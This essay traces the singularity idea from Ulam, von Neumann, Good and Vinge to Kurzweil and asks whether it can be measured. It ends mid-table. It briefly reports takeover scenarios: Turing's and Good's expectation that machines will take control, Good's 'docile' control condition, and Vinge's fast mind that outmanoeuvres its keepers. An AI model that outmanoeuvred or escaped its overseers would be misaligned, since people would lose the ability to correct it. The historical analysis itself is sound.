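# The technological singularity: the history of the idea and the dispute over whether it can be measured

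## What "singularity" means and what measuring it would require

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period when accelerating technical progress, especially in machine intelligence, would end human affairs as people have known them. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Good never used the word "singularity", as Danaylov points out in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the word its present sense in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 and in a 1993 essay, describing a future in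 which superhuman minds take history beyond human understanding. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, a book of trend charts in which he put the date around 2045.

In 2026 several heads of AI companies declared that the singularity had begun. Whether that claim can be true or false depends on what "singularity" means and whether anyone could measure it. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, the introduction to a volume of essays by defenders and critics, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) found that the contributors disagreed about whether the singularity is an event or a period, whether machines or enhanced humans would bring it about, and whether it has happened before. They wrote that this much disagreement casts doubt on whether the notion is coherent.

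### Three meanings under one word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, sorted most discussion of the singularity into three positions. For each, he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

Kurzweil's position is accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate how much changes. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely.

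The intelligence explosion, an idea Yudkowsky credits to Good and himself, assumes that intelligence is the source of technology. If a technology raises intelligence, that greater intelligence can produce better technology, which can raise intelligence further. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces minds far beyond human intelligence before physical limits stop it.

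Vinge describes the singularity as a prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon". The core claim is that minds greater than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that nobody can foresee that future at all. To know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, and to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least that clever.

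The core claims are compatible and support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing hardware, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction about 2099. This contradicts Vinge's strong claim that nobody can predict anything after that arrival. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, on which progress should leave the old curve once the designers themselves run at the speed of transistors. Kurzweil's chart has the same problem over a shorter period. He expects human-level machines by 2029 and extends his curves to 2045, well into the period that Vinge's strong claim treats as unpredictable. Vinge's claim is consistent with forecasting when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, but not with charting what happens afterward.

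In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil explained that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that hides the interior from outside observers. He said that seeing past it is difficult but not impossible. This removes the contradiction, but it also gives up most of the idea of a prediction horizon, because the future has always been hard to see.

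The origin of the metaphor is disputed. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's CITP, traces the word to mathematics, where it applies when a quantity's growth rate goes to infinity. Eden and colleagues think the black hole was the stronger influence. Vinge's 1983 text supports their view, since it compares the coming transition to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Kurzweil instead uses the event horizon, the black hole's edge, where densities do not become infinite as they do at the centre.

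Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature before reducing them to roughly the same three groups. One of the nine is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth is fastest and begins to slow. Because some writers use the word this way, two people could agree that the singularity will come in 2030 but disagree about whether growth will slow afterwards. Yudkowsky rejects this usage because it defines a point without arguing that anything follows from passing it.

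### A quantity, its accelerated growth and a discontinuity

Eden and colleagues proposed that every account of the singularity combines acceleration with discontinuity, and they described acceleration as a rate of growth "in some quantity". In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad made that quantity a separate part of the definition, which is more useful for testing. In his version, which he credits to Eden and colleagues, a singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

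The candidate quantities have little in common, and a rise in one does not imply a rise in the others. Eden and colleagues' list includes computations per second per dollar, the total output of goods and services, the density of energy flow through a system, and the spacing of evolutionary milestones such as the first vertebrates and the first mammals. Thorstad chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents because that is the best-known form of the hypothesis, and grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense when applied to machines.

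Thorstad distinguishes two senses of "accelerated growth". Growth accelerates in the absolute sense if the quantity gains more units each year than the year before, and in the relative sense if its percentage gain rises each year. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so it accelerates only in the absolute sense. It can also be slow. At 2% a year, a quantity takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have therefore assumed faster-than-exponential growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

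The discontinuity is the vaguest part. Thorstad collects some attempts to say how much growth it would take. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Neither description comes with a scale on which a mouse, a person and a machine all have scores, so neither gives a threshold that can be measured. Eden and colleagues suggest that IQ might stop being a meaningful measure for superintelligent minds. If that breakdown is the discontinuity, IQ scores cannot record it.

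### How an equation reaches infinity

The mathematical sense of the word is narrower. An equation can reach infinity at an ordinary calendar date, and a simple one shows how:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here x is the quantity and dx/dt is the amount it gains per year. The constant k scales the growth rate, and the exponent e sets how strongly that rate depends on x. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^e. If e is zero, the rate stays at k, which is exponential growth. If e is negative, the rate falls as x gets larger. If e is positive, the rate rises as x gets larger, and the growth is hyperbolic.

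If x starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10% a year whatever the value of e. With e = 0, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With e = 1, the growth rate rises to 20% a year when x reaches 2 and 100% a year when it reaches 10. The first doubling takes 5 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years. The quantity reaches 1,000 with less than four days left in year 10, and a million with about five minutes left.

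| e | Kind of growth | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1,000,000 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | slower than exponential | 43 | 612 | 19,980 | never |
| 0 | exponential | 23 | 69 | 138 | never |
| 0.1 | hyperbolic | 21 | 50 | 75 | year 100 |
| 1 | hyperbolic | 9 | just under 10 | just under 10 | year 10 |

For any positive e, the curve reaches infinity 1/(e·k) years from the start. The row for e = 0.1 shows a problem for anyone forecasting from a data series. After ten years, that curve stands at 2.87 and the plain exponential at 2.72, a gap of about 5% that could easily go unnoticed in rough data. At year 100, the exponential has reached about 22,000, while the hyperbola has no finite value.

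Sandberg reviewed growth models from economics, demography and computer science and concluded that infinities of this sort arise generically wherever knowledge helps to produce knowledge with increasing returns, meaning wherever e is above zero. The hard question, in his view, is whether any model that corresponds closely to reality has that property.

The people who use these models usually don't expect the infinity to happen either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that improve AI, doubts that anyone in the field does. Modellers expect the equation to stop matching the world at some earlier time. Sandberg compares this to gravity, where Newton's and Einstein's equations both contain singularities that mark the limits of the theory. A hyperbolic model may fit very well over a large range before it fails, so "nothing real is infinite" is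 a poor objection to it. But on this reading, year 10 in the example is a date by which the equation must already have broken down rather than a forecast of an event, and the equation gives no information about what replaces it.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives two further results that limit what we can infer from rising growth rates. First, a quantity can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date. If dx/dt = x·log(x), the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but x grows only as an exponential of an exponential. A quantity that grew 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would also never reach infinity. Second, whether a process has a singularity depends on the whole course of the feedback, so measurements over a finite stretch cannot settle the question unless one assumes the form of the equation in advance. Even a positive e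 measured today is only limited evidence of an explosion, because the returns could change later.

### The missing knee and the hidden ceiling

Exponential curves have no "knee", or bend where slow growth turns explosive, although popular accounts often say that progress has reached one. Plotted over 50 years on ordinary graph paper, the e = 0 curve from the last section looks flat until about year 20, then shoots up. Plotted over 100 years, the same curve looks flat until about year 70. The bend appears thirty years before the right-hand edge in both plots because the curve is then at one-twentieth of the plot's height, and anything lower looks flat. Someone in 1950 with a chart ending that year would have seen a bend too. The writer Kevin Kelly made this point against Kurzweil in an essay for his online book The Technium, arguing that the apparent take-off to infinity on an exponential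 is always "just about now".

A hyperbola has a special date that stays the same however one draws the axes. Anyone who says that a particular moment is coming therefore needs either evidence that growth is hyperbolic or a reason independent of the curve to care about some level on it, such as the level at which machines can do the work of their designers.

Early data hide ceilings as well. A logistic curve looks exponential at first and then levels off, and its equation is the exponential one with a brake attached:

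dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K)

where K is the ceiling. While x is tiny compared with K the bracket is close to 1 and the brake does nothing visible. Give the curve the same start as before, x = 1 and k = 0.1, with a ceiling of 1,000. At year 20 the exponential stands at 7.39 and the logistic at 7.34. At year 40, after more than fiftyfold growth, they are 5% apart. At year 69 the exponential reaches 1,000 and the logistic has reached only 500, with its fastest growth just then ending.

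The percentage by which the logistic curve falls short of the exponential is about equal to the percentage of the ceiling it has already reached. An observer whose measurements are accurate to within 5% will not notice the gap until the quantity reaches about a twentieth of its ceiling. Until then, the observer cannot tell from the data whether the ceiling is twenty times the present level or a million times.

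In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the forecaster Theodore Modis argues that all natural growth processes that look exponential turn out to be S-curves. He charitably interprets Kurzweil's knee as the point where the S-curve starts to depart from the exponential, which would leave only about a factor of ten in growth. The arithmetic is sound, since a curve that has fallen 10% below the exponential is at a tenth of its ceiling. The premise is weaker. The fact that past exponentials bent is a reason to expect this one to bend, but it doesn't show where, and the data can't show where until the shortfall appears. The same uncertainty weakens forecasts that extend the exponential for another forty years.

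### What a measurable claim needs

Eden and colleagues asked contributors to their volume to present the singularity as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". They also asked what, if anything, is accelerating, by which metric, and whether and how evidence could refute the claim. One can turn these questions into a short list of what a claim about the singularity must specify before a measurement can count for or against it.

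1. A variable: a named quantity, with a unit.
2. A procedure: who measures it, from what data and by what rules, all fixed before the result is in.
3. A threshold: the value that counts as the event.
4. An outcome that would count against the claim, with a date by which it would have to show.

The first three make up an operational definition. The fourth is what lets the claim be wrong.

Whether AI progress looks exponential can depend on the variable used to measure it. Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that on this scale the programs have improved at a roughly steady, linear pace. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Neither scale is wrong, so "AI is improving exponentially" means little unless the scale is specified. A claim that a quantity becomes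 infinite depends less on the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Even so, some infinities are harmless. If a system stops making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, while its share of correct answers only reaches 100%. The only change this requires is that the system now does its tasks perfectly.

Loose procedures are most harmful when the data are historical turning points, because someone has to decide which events count. Sandberg warns that we have more records of recent times, that recent events look more dramatic, and that people compiling a list can pick points that fit their expectations without noticing. His survey includes Gerald Hawkins's formula for the dates of "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thought. The formula is based on five data points and converges on 2053.

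Claims that fail the fourth requirement can be hard to spot because they often sound like observations. For example, "We are at the knee of the curve" seems true at every date on an exponential, so no date could show it to be false. An invented claim that passes is that world economic output, adjusted for inflation and taken from the World Bank's figures, will double within a single calendar year before 2050. It has a variable, a source, a threshold and a deadline, and it would be false if no such doubling had happened by 1 January 2050. Even if output did double, people could still dispute whether human affairs as they knew them had ended.

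Yudkowsky's three schools differ in how well they can meet the requirements on this list. Accelerating change can meet all of them if its defenders commit to a data series and a date. The intelligence explosion has a clear mechanism but no agreed unit. Sandberg adds that historical growth data can probably neither support nor undermine it, because it concerns a feedback loop that need not have been running in the past. He says such data probably can't support or undermine the prediction horizon either.

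The horizon is the hardest to quantify. Sandberg cites one attempt, a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set prices step by step. Small errors about the starting state can grow exponentially, making forecasts useless after a calculable time. This horizon can be measured in units of time, but it comes from the instability of markets and would exist even if no machine ever became more intelligent than a person. A correct, detailed forecast of what superhuman minds go on to do would count against Vinge's claim of a horizon. Someone could write such a forecast today, but nobody can check it until those minds exist.

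## The documents: Ulam's sentence of 1958, its forerunners and Vinge's essays

The belief that John von Neumann predicted a technological singularity rests on one sentence by Ulam, his friend of 25 years. It appears in *John von Neumann* (1958), Ulam's obituary of him in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. The sentence is at the foot of page 5, among Ulam's memories of what von Neumann liked to talk about.

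### Ulam's sentence

Ulam recalls that one conversation with von Neumann "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live. This "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam then moves on to von Neumann's sense of humour. He doesn't date the conversation or say which of them brought up the word "singularity". He also doesn't mention thinking machines or name any quantity that could be plotted.

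Just before this, Ulam quotes von Neumann directly, worrying that human interests may change and that "the present curiosities in science may cease". The singularity sentence comes after the quotation and is Ulam's own prose, so it is a mistake to print it as von Neumann's words. "Gives the appearance" could be von Neumann's caution, or Ulam's, or something they settled on after one of the hours-long talks that Ulam describes. Because the sentence follows the worry about science, the singularity might even be a point where civilization loses interest in research. The order of two sentences is weak evidence for that reading, but nothing in the passage supports one in which machines outgrow people.

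Ulam sent a draft to Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study, on 30 December 1957, explaining that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The institute's archives hold the draft and the letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he "would not change a word". Ulam revised some of the wording before publication, but the singularity sentence is the same in the draft and in print, so an editor did not add it and Ulam was still content with it when he revised. The draft does not independently confirm the conversation, because both versions rely on Ulam's memory.

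Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term from the theory of complex functions. At a pole, the simpler kind of singularity, the size of the function goes to infinity from every direction. At an essential singularity, the function has no limit, not even infinity. For example, e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at z = 0. It goes to infinity as z approaches 0 through positive real values and to zero as z approaches through negative ones. Within any region around the point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. In its technical sense, the phrase suits a loss of predictability better than explosive growth.

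On the next page, Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first defined, and a singularity is a point where such an extension fails. Ulam doesn't combine the two remarks into a theory that history can be extrapolated only up to a certain point, and "some essential singularity" may be just a figure of speech.

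Even a firm belief of von Neumann's would not prove much. Ulam says that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct". But after the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to happen almost immediately, and it didn't. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of history, perhaps because he relied too much on game theory.

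### What von Neumann published in 1955

Von Neumann's own essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, is better evidence of what he thought about accelerating technology. He argued that the world was heading for a crisis because technology was running out of room. The industrial revolution had made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster. Because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, these advances let people do larger things in the same time rather than the same things sooner, so the effects of technology spread over more territory. Until the early twentieth century there was more territory to spread over, which kept the strains bearable. By the 1950s the effects were reaching the scale of the globe.

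His main example was war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive as military units. Soon, he wrote, existing nations would be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. One could at least try to measure the quantity in this argument, the area that a technical operation affects. That area has an obvious maximum, and nothing in the argument grows to infinity.

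In the essay, computers are tools for calculation, process control and planning. Von Neumann called progress in control and communication "explosive", but he did not describe a machine with a mind. In an article on military science, he estimated that the total capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a rate of about a thousandfold in ten years. He gave this as an example of how complicated weapons work had become, and did not discuss machines that might outthink their makers.

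He did expect the political effects of new technology to be hard to foresee, and called such transformations "not *a priori* predictable". But he considered this an ordinary lesson of history, since smaller inventions had also transformed politics and most people's first guesses about the results had been wrong. His own guesses in the essay included free energy and deliberate control of the climate within a few decades. He ended by hoping that humanity would survive, as it had survived similar tests before.

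If von Neumann's conversation with Ulam was about this same worry, the "singularity" was a political crisis on a finite planet. This seems to me the most likely reading, because it is the view von Neumann published. But it is still a guess, since we don't have a date for the conversation.

### Acceleration and machine successors before 1958

Others had already written about accelerating progress and about machines that replace their makers. In his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795), the French mathematician Condorcet argued that advances in science improve teaching and that better teaching speeds up science. Writing about the human lifespan, he also distinguished growth that approaches a limit from growth that eventually passes any given limit. Mahendra Prasad claimed in *AI Magazine* in 2019 that Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion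 mathematically. Because Condorcet's feedback loop depends on education and involves no machines, the claim holds only if the term is defined broadly enough to cover accelerating knowledge of any kind that radically changes humanity.

In "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler described machines as a new kind of life that people were breeding as their own successors. He thought it only a question of time before humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and he recommended destroying every machine immediately. In his account people improve the machines, so it gives no reason to expect runaway improvement at machine speed.

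In *The Education of Henry Adams*, the American historian Henry Adams used coal as his measure of progress and estimated that world coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In a 1909 essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", he proposed that the length of each phase of thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, ending in 1900, would give way to an electric phase of about seventeen years and then to an "ethereal" one of about four, bringing thought to its limit in 1921.

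This forecast gave a date and proved wrong. It also had a flaw that he could have found when he wrote it. The result depends on whether time is counted in years or months, and a law of history can't depend on that. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so in months the electric phase lasts five years. The ethereal phase then lasts less than eight months, and thought reaches its limit in 1905, four years before the essay.

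Machines that design better machines had appeared in fiction by 1932, in John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution", where the last of the successive machines are beings of pure force that outlive humanity. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing predicted that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Citing Butler, he expected them to take control eventually. Turing's machines improve through learning and conversation, whereas Good's 1965 paper relies chiefly on machines designing better machines.

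### How Vinge joined the word to the mechanism

As a magazine editor, Campbell rejected an early story of Vinge's about a superintelligent human, with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge spent much of his career as a novelist trying to work out how to write about superintelligence.

Vinge first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to a 2001 recollection in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He thought that after human-level machine intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so what followed would be in some sense unknowable. His *Omni* column came out in January 1983, and his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

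In the *Omni* passage, Vinge gives greater-than-human intelligence as the cause of the singularity and compares the event to a black hole. The comparison appealed to him because it conveyed the loss of prediction. The Long Now Foundation pairs his metaphor with a line from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that at the singularity in a black hole the laws of science "and our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge names neither Ulam nor Good in the passage where he introduces the word.

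Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, quotes Ulam's sentence and then Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. By his own account, Vinge looked for precursors when NASA asked him for the talk. He may have read Ulam long before, but he had already been using the word "singularity" for a decade when he drew the now familiar line of descent from von Neumann through Good to himself.

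Vinge wrote in 1993 that "Von Neumann even uses the term singularity", and he repeated the point in 2001, but Ulam's text doesn't establish that von Neumann used the word. Vinge was more careful about the idea itself. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb.

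This change of cause removes a constraint in von Neumann's essay, where human reaction times keep most activities at the old pace, so acceleration spreads geographically until it reaches the limits of the Earth. In Vinge's account, minds that may run much faster than ours do the thinking, so the pace itself can rise. Vinge also changes the consequence. Ulam wrote of human affairs that could not continue, but did not say whether anyone could foresee what would replace them. When Vinge summarized von Neumann's notion in 2001 as progress so advanced that "the situation would be unknowable", he read his own idea of a prediction horizon into the older sentence.

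Other writers soon blurred the distinction between Ulam's meaning and Vinge's again. The dictionary quotes a 1989 story by M. Stiegler in which a character credits Vinge with the idea but explains it as technical change so fast that keeping up will overwhelm us, which is closer to Ulam's sentence than to what Vinge meant.

### Four routes and no finishing line

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive, within about thirty years:

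- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and hardware's steady progress was his main reason for confidence. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

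Having several routes makes the event more likely but also harder to recognize. Vinge gave no test for when a network has woken up or when its users have become superhuman. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. By that measure, the third route was complete in 1993. He clearly didn't think so, which means he had another standard in mind, but he never stated it.

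Vinge thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, whom he imagined protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters".

### The argument for a prediction horizon

Vinge's argument starts from evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, in which each variant is tested in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials much faster still would be as far from us as we are from the other animals, and would create even more intelligent minds on a shorter timescale. At that point "our models must be discarded". In *Technological Singularity*, the version published in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, he changed this to "our old models", which leaves room for new ones.

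Vinge recognized that speed alone doesn't make a mind unknowable. He called a human-like mind running faster "weak superhumanity". Such a mind could outmanoeuvre its keepers, but a patient historian might still follow its reasoning afterwards. A horizon to human understanding requires a difference in kind, which he called "strong superhumanity". Here he relied on an analogy, asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

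The analogy has one important weakness. Around 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on the essay from a dozen or so readers, and Vinge replied to them. By Vinge's account, Hanson objected that a creature that has reached the human level of thought might be able to understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Dogs never reached that level, so their failure is little evidence that we would fail too. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He now found it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person, but would receive extraordinarily good intuitions from the parts of the mind beneath it. He was still intuitively inclined towards the stronger claim.

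His wording had also softened. In a *Wired* interview that Elon University dates to 1995, he said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In his later replies to Hanson's group, his starting claim was that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which means only that forecasting will get harder, not that it will be impossible beyond the singularity. He added that he had never meant that anything becomes infinite, and that this implication was probably the name's greatest weakness.

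Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for people who might otherwise think seriously about what comes next. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and that if the transition is slow, doing so is "a matter of life and death". I don't see how that fits the strong claim, since speculation can only save lives if some of it is likely to be right.

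The closest Vinge came to direct evidence for the horizon was the experience of science-fiction writers like himself. In 1983 he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed an intervening nuclear war to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. In 1993 he described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". In a later comment on the essay, he said they had acquired "a bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots. This is good evidence that such machines are hard to write about, but forecasting doesn't require characters whose thoughts a reader can follow, as a novel does. Someone who couldn't write a superhuman mind's dialogue might still predict roughly how much electricity it will use.

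### The signs Vinge told people to watch for

Vinge offered observations that would suggest whether a singularity was approaching, including some that would count against his prediction. These come closer to a test than anything in Ulam or von Neumann.

| Sign | When he gave it | What it suggests | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation takes higher- and higher-level jobs, and the unemployment lasts | 1993 and 1998 | a singularity is coming | how many jobs, and for how long |
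| Radical ideas become commonplace sooner | 1993 | a singularity is coming | how to date an idea's acceptance |
| Computer hardware begins to level off in the early 2000s | 1993 | no singularity | how much it must slow |
| Engineers use non-deterministic, biological methods for very powerful systems | 1998 | a singularity is coming | which systems count |
| The most effective research groups no longer run badly short of skilled people | 1998 | a singularity is coming | what counts as a bad shortage |

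Of Vinge's signs, only the one about hardware had a date, and none had a threshold. Another sign was the faster spread of ideas. Vinge felt that the time an idea took to catch on had fallen from decades to about eighteen months, but added that this might just be his imagination failing with age. Lasting unemployment could be measured, but ordinary automation might cause it without any superhuman mind.

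The software sign comes from a scenario in which the singularity never happens. Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 explaining the failure by "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a joke principle that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same fixed amount to what the software could do, so exponential progress in chips would yield only linear progress in programs. He conceded that he had not defined the "effectiveness" of software quantitatively, so nobody could check the principle as it stood.

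Vinge would bet on the Counterpoint if programming remained a matter of deterministic engineering, and on the singularity if the most powerful systems came to be "best described in animal (or at least biological) terms" within ten or fifteen years. Since about 2012 the leading AI systems have been neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing out rule by rule. This supports Vinge's view of how powerful software would develop, but it has little bearing on his horizon, because researchers also struggle to explain the inner workings of small trained networks that are far from superhuman.

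## Argument from premises: Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the best-known statement of how machines could design better machines, the mechanism that Vinge later linked to the word "singularity". Good offered no data and argued from a definition, in one paragraph of a paper more than fifty pages long. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI, calls the paragraph "a simple and elegant proof", but one of its steps doesn't follow.

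### A paper about brains

Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where they also talked about intelligent machines. He gave talks on ultraintelligent machines in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963, amended it slightly in May 1964 and published it in 1965.

The idea was older than the talks. Good cites three of his earlier pieces, the first a book review from 1951. Another, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is the text of a lecture on early artificial neural networks that he gave at IBM in December 1958. There he defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve, and described a second type of learning that improves the method of making those changes, "and so on".

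The 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good offers little argument for this beyond remarking that the machine would give people a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve many of their social problems. He borrows an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and values the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He adds that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant.

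Much of the rest of the paper is a theory of the brain. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, so he wanted to know how real brains store memories and meanings. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. An assembly is a large group of neurons that are active together for up to about half a second, and it usually corresponds to a single element of consciousness. Good added the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group that typically stays active for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up. Associated assemblies share subassemblies, so those still active from recent thoughts help determine which thought comes next.

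Good's example is someone reciting pi from memory. The reciter can't work out the next digit from the last one alone, since the same digit turns up in many places. But if no six-digit run repeats in the part they have learned, the last six digits are enough to determine the next one. The fading traces of 415926, for instance, would single out 5.

He also argued that linking meanings takes less space than linking wordings. If people can word each of two propositions in a hundred ways, linking every wording of one to every wording of the other takes 10,000 links, while linking their meanings takes one.

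All of this concerns how to build the first machine, so it doesn't bear on the explosion. Good expected machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use. His guess about neural networks has held up well, since today's leading AI systems are built on them, but that doesn't confirm what he expected later machines to do.

### The docile machine and Good's change of mind

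The famous paragraph ends by calling the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that writers who quote the paragraph usually cut this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence. Good himself omits the condition when he repeats the claim in his conclusions.

The condition applies to the "last invention" claim and not to the explosion, since an uncontrolled machine could still design a better one. It is also an odd safeguard, because Good seems to assume that people won't work out for themselves how to control the machine, so they would have to trust instructions from the machine they are trying to control.

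Barrat had thought of Good as an optimist like Kurzweil. After Good's death in 2009, he visited Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, and met Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for thirty years. She told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She gave him a biographical note that Good had written in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award. In the note, Good writes about himself in the third person. He quotes his old sentence about survival and "now suspects" that "survival" should be "extinction". He also writes that "we are lemmings" and that international competition will make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

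The evidence for this reversal is Barrat's transcription of a note that he thinks probably only Pendleton knew about. In the note as Barrat quotes it, Good gives up his hope for a good outcome but keeps his argument and still expects machines to surpass people.

### From a better machine to an explosion

Good's paragraph has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This is its definition.
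2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile.

It also needs an unstated premise, that somebody will build the first one, which Good thought more likely than not before 2000.

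In the third step, Good doesn't specify what the new machines are better than. If he means better than anything a person can design, the step follows from the definition. But an explosion requires the machine to design something better than itself. One could argue that because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it surpasses them at design, it should be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself.

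Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but a large number of people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine, using factories and the best earlier computers. The machine could far surpass each of those people and still accomplish less than all of them together. Enough copies might make up the difference, but that depends on what each copy costs, and Good expected the first machine to be extremely expensive.

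Even if every machine does design a better one, the fourth step doesn't follow, because the earlier steps don't establish how much better each machine is or how long it takes to design. An explosion has to mean large further growth, not just leaving human intelligence far behind, because the first ultraintelligent machine has by definition already done that before it designs anything.

A simple series shows the gap. Let the first machine score 100 on an imaginary scale of intelligence. It designs a machine that scores 110, a gain of 10. The next gain is 5, the one after that is 2.5, and each later gain is half the one before. The scores run 100, 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on, and after n generations the score is

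120 − 20·(1/2)^n

Every machine designs a better one, forever, and none of them ever reaches 120.

Faster machines don't raise this limit. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years, but the score never passes 120.

The outcome depends on the ratio of each gain to the one before it. If the first gain is g and the ratio q is below 1, the gains add up to g/(1 − q). The table uses the same machine, starting at 100, and the same first gain of 10.

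| Each gain, as a share of the one before | Score after 10 generations | Score after 100 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 90% | 165 | 200 | 200 |
| 99% | 196 | 734 | 1,100 |
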